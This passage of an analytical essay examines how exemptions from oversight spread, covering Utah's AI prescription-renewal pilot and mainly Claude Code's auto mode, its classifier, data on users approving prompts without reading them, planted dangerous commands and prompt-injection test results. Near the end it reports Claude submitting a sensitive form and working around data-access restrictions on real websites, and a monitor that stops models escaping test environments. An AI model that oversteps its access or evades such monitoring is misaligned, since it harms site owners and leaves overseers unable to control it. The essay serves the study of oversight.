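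Before the launch, Doctronic said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News (2026)). But in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription and the physician would not. Without the review, those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy, though some physicians may only have been cautious, and the sample was small. The trial was still in its first phase then, so it can't yet show what happens when physicians review less.

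Utah has since admitted a second company, Legion Health, with explicit pass marks. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they check in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Doctronic's early agreement rate would not have met this standard. The Utah Department of Commerce also excludes controlled drugs and antipsychotics, and requires the AI to refer a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

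The first test is fairly easy to pass, though. A company passes if physicians disagree with its system in at most four of 250 cases. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of passing. Its higher disagreement rate would almost certainly show up in the next 1,000 cases, but by then patients would already have received the drugs.

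More seriously, the test depends on the oversight it is meant to replace. If physicians see the AI's recommendation first and approve it without much thought, agreement rises and the system qualifies for less supervision. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases in the published results, although the state has begun an independent review. Utah could get a better measure by having some physicians decide without seeing the AI's answer, or by planting renewal requests that clearly should be refused and counting how many the reviewers approve.

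News about the trial could also mislead people before the exemption takes effect. The headline of Constantin's article said that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". A patient or nurse who read only the headline might think AI no longer needs a doctor's check in this kind of work, even though physicians reviewed every renewal in the first phase.

### Which changes got through

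None of these cases shows a weaker product reaching the market because a regulator had exempted a better one. Harrison.ai argued most directly that one product's approval should count toward the next, and the FDA rejected that argument. Where regulators loosened rules, they gave other reasons. The FDA was reinterpreting an exclusion Congress wrote in 2016, and Utah wanted patients to get their medicines faster. Legion Health's entry widened Utah's experiment, but the company has to pass its own tests.

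The procedure may have mattered as much as the arguments. Both attempts to exempt radiology software had to go through public comment, and both failed after experts objected. The FDA issued its decision-support guidance as final with no formal comment period, as Covington notes, and Utah made its agreement with Doctronic without asking the medical board. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the guidance was also a smaller change than the failed exemptions would have been. But the cases suggest that an exemption is more likely to widen through guidance and waivers than through a formal change that gives opponents advance notice.

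Under the formal route, a petition succeeds if the FDA does nothing for 180 days. The National Center for Health Research says the agency has long been short of staff. An understaffed FDA could therefore exempt a whole type of device by missing a deadline, without anyone deciding that the devices were safe.

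## AI coding agents: permission rules and how users supervise

The maker of a coding agent can relax human oversight without a regulator's permission by changing the default setting in a software update. The best documented case is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic has published its permission rules and data on how people supervise the agent. Since March 2026, it has exempted some of its models from most permission prompts and kept the prompts for others, so a user can switch between the two levels of oversight by choosing a different model.

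Anthropic certifies its own product here. It hired outside firms for some of the tests, but it decided which results were good enough, and it benefits commercially from agents that people can leave running.

### From permission prompts to auto mode

Claude Code used to ask for approval, by default, before it changed any file or ran any command. Users who found this tiresome could turn off the checks entirely, which Anthropic advised against outside isolated machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a middle course in March 2026, at first only as a preview for customers on the company's Team plan. A second AI model, the classifier, took over most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

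1. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. The classifier compares other actions with a list of dangerous kinds and with what the user has asked for.
3. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

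Auto mode removes approval in advance, but the user can still choose to watch, interrupt and check the finished work.

On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it, though they might see a one-time prompt to switch. Prompts for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, gained an option that approves the command and turns on auto mode. Large companies and customers of cloud providers had to opt in at first. By late November auto mode was the default for them too, except in organisations with settings for American health privacy law. Administrators can still turn it off.

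### Which models qualified

Anthropic's main lines of models are Haiku, the smallest and cheapest, then Sonnet, Opus and Fable. The table gives the rules on which of them could run in auto mode for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. It draws on the launch announcement and later versions of *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's documentation. API customers connect their own software to the models.

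| 2026 | Plans with auto mode | Eligible models | Default for new sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Team | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Manual approval |
| April | Team, Enterprise, API | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Manual approval |
| June | All | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or later | Manual approval |
| September | All | Sonnet 4.6 or later, Opus 4.6 or later, Fable | Auto mode on Pro, Max and Team |
| November | All | Haiku 5.5 added | Auto mode on all plans |

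Much of the growth came from the words "or later", which Anthropic first applied to Opus in June. Since then, each new Opus model has qualified because of its name. Harrison.ai similarly asked the FDA to count one product's clearance towards the next. But Anthropic makes these models itself, publishes a safety report with each release and can switch auto mode off remotely, so it has more control over the next model than the FDA would have had over an exempt device.

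The addition of Haiku 5.5 looks more like institutional drift. In September Anthropic still excluded every Haiku model from auto mode, and two months later it had admitted one. However, Haiku 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.6, and a small new model can be safer than a large old one. If Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 in auto mode and it passed, people supervise it less by design, which isn't spillover. The test results Anthropic published in August don't show whether it did, because the only Claude models they list as tested in auto mode are Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

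The exemption from permission prompts still doesn't cover older models. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't qualify in March and hadn't by late November. Users don't have to remember which models are excluded, because Claude Code detects them and starts their sessions in manual mode. Shop staff enforcing mask rules, by contrast, couldn't tell which customers were exempt.

Even in manual mode, though, users often don't approve every command. In June, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any code written in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly as permissive.

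Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the classifier can review the commands they cover, and restores them as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Suppose someone with a broad rule for Python switches from Opus 5 to Opus 4.5, which is excluded from auto mode. The session leaves auto mode, so the classifier stops reviewing Python commands, and the restored rule lets them run without a prompt. Opus 4.5's Python commands then get no advance review, even though it is supposed to get more review than Opus 5.

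This is a gap in the boundary, but it counts as spillover only if auto mode led people to write the rules. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but without a figure from before March, we can't tell whether auto mode sped this up. Auto mode may have slowed the growth, since people using it have fewer prompts to get rid of. Anthropic could close the gap by also suspending broad rules for excluded models.

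### How closely people read the prompts

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement, and Anthropic suspects that many were clicking without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts probably concern routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything, but people can reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they spotted a danger.

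Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

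The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, people were poor at catching the classifier's mistakes. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If people had checked every command it allowed, they would have caught only six more commands.

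The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the decline, showing people fewer prompts could leave them more alert for the rest, and that extra attention could offset spillover. But even early in a session, they failed to refuse about five in six dangerous commands. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because hasty testers could have got through more prompts than careful ones.

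Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the set-up may have made the classifier look better than it is. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers on a real project would probably be more careful. A planted command also has little to do with the user's task, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's request should catch it easily. In real work, the harder cases are actions that go a little beyond what the user wanted.

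Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. The classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and that it should not replace such review where a mistake could damage critical systems.

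The August experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier work also tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or kind of work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems didn't flag.

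If the testers were typical, people who used the excluded models were already not very vigilant. Even if all of them stopped reading prompts, only about 14 more of every 100 dangerous commands would get through. The increase could be much larger for a careful minority, which the average would not show.

Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93% when auto mode was new and 97% by August, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. This may be spillover, if people who had got used to auto mode paid less attention to the prompts they still saw. But newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and Anthropic may have counted different users or prompts the second time. Impatient users had probably left manual mode by then, which should have pushed refusals up. We can't separate these effects using the two percentages alone.

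### What changed as users gained experience

Users were already letting Claude Code act without prior approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

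Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of vigilance. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was less positive than Anthropic, concluding that experienced users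 grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Once a user has turned off the permission prompts, interrupting is the main remaining way to stop an action, so interruptions would have to rise just to maintain the same level of oversight.

Less intervention can also be reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

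The strongest hint that habit shapes supervision comes from the longest unattended runs. In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold had risen smoothly to more than 45 minutes, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. If users reassessed their trust with each model, a better one should have produced a sudden increase. Instead, they seem to have grown used to the tool as a whole. Anthropic later reported that the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which is ample time for habits to form.

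Someone who trusts the tool rather than the model might supervise a weaker model just as loosely, much as people in the experiments across systems carried their expectations from one task to the next. But the smooth rise could also have other explanations. The product kept improving between releases, users took on more ambitious projects, and people may adopt a new model over several weeks rather than on its first day. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

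The study can't show whether people who relaxed their oversight of a strong model also relaxed it for a weak one, because its figures on approval and interruption combine all models. It also ended before March, so it covers a period when there was no exemption that could spread. The most experienced users were also unusual. The analysis by experience covered only people who had signed up after 19 September, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and may have been keener on automation from the start.

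As with driver assistance, people began supervising less before anything was certified, so a study of auto mode would have to subtract that trend. It would also have to count the agent's own questions, which the February study treats as an important kind of oversight. Claude was seeking approval or confirmation before acting in 11% of the cases where it stopped by itself. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, so the new default may remove some of these checks along with the permission prompts.

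Anthropic used its findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Its experiment with paid testers supports that argument, since most testers approved the dangerous command, but the company also has a commercial reason to oppose such laws. It proposes instead that people should be in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, which would be harder for a regulator to check than a record of approvals.

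### A comparison that Anthropic could make

Pro, Max and Team users got the new default in mid-August, while Enterprise and cloud customers were still starting in manual mode in late September. For several weeks, only the first group had the exemption by default, which is close to the comparison needed to test for spillover.

Researchers at Anthropic could compare how supervision of an excluded model, such as Haiku 4.5, changed among people in each group who also used it. A harmless version of the paid experiment, in which volunteers agree to see an occasional planted prompt during their normal work, would measure this better than refusal rates alone, which also depend on what the model proposes. If the share of planted commands that people refuse while using Haiku 4.5 fell from 14% to 9% in the first group and from 14% to 12% in the second, the new default would account for three of the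 five points lost in the first group.

The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, with one planted command each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 12%. It is too late to plant prompts in those weeks, but Anthropic could do so the next time it widens the exemption in stages. Its existing records could show whether people in the first group became more likely to turn off all checks, or to write broad rules, when they used an excluded model. But the groups differ in other ways, since many Enterprise users must follow their employer's rules.

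### Other vendors and the growing pile of code

One company's exemption could have effects beyond that company if it leads competitors to relax oversight of less tested agents. By 17 July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Anthropic changed its default four weeks later, so Auto-review can't have been a response to that change. It could have been a response to the launch in March, but both companies had users who disliked constant prompts, and they could easily have arrived at similar solutions separately. Adding an optional mode is also a smaller step than changing the default. To show that vendors followed each other, a researcher would need the dates on which Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and similar agents changed their default settings for new users.

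Similar modes don't necessarily give similar protection. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test how often hidden instructions in web pages and other material could make an agent harm its user. The firm ran 720 attacks on each model.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with checks off | 0.09% on average |
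| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the figures for Codex may be out of date. The second row is still useful. Anthropic's models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, so most of the protection in this test came from the model. That is a good reason to limit an exemption to models that have passed a test, and for users not to assume that automatic review makes every agent safe. A programmer who learns to rely on auto mode and then gives another company's agent the same freedom could be taking a much larger risk.

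Relaxed approval also moves human oversight to a later stage. When nobody approves the individual steps, the main human check left is often the review of the finished code. The robotics company Nuro, for example, runs agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though keen adopters may have produced more anyway.

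A firm could check whether review keeps up with the growing number of changes by tracking the share it later reverses. A steady share would be somewhat reassuring about quality, but it wouldn't show that people still reviewed each change as carefully, because a firm reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. Errors that careless reviewers missed could stay in the program uncounted. A steady share also means more errors in total when output grows. If a team that accepted 100 changes a month and reversed two doubles its output, it reverses four at the same rate. And if reviewers did become less careful, the workload alone could explain it, since output can grow without any exemption.

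### A restriction for every model

In October 2026 Anthropic tightened its rules. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

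Even so, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the cut covered all evaluations and would last until Anthropic could guarantee control of its agents. It therefore applied to every model under test, including those that Anthropic had exempted from permission prompts when customers used them.

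Anthropic had already added supervision after the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes an automatic monitor for evaluations that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

So an exemption in one part of a company doesn't have to loosen its rules elsewhere. But the internet cutoff was a response to incidents, not to the exemption, so it isn't a contrast effect. It also limits what a model can reach without making anyone watch the model more closely. Anthropic didn't extend this caution to customers. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team users the following week.
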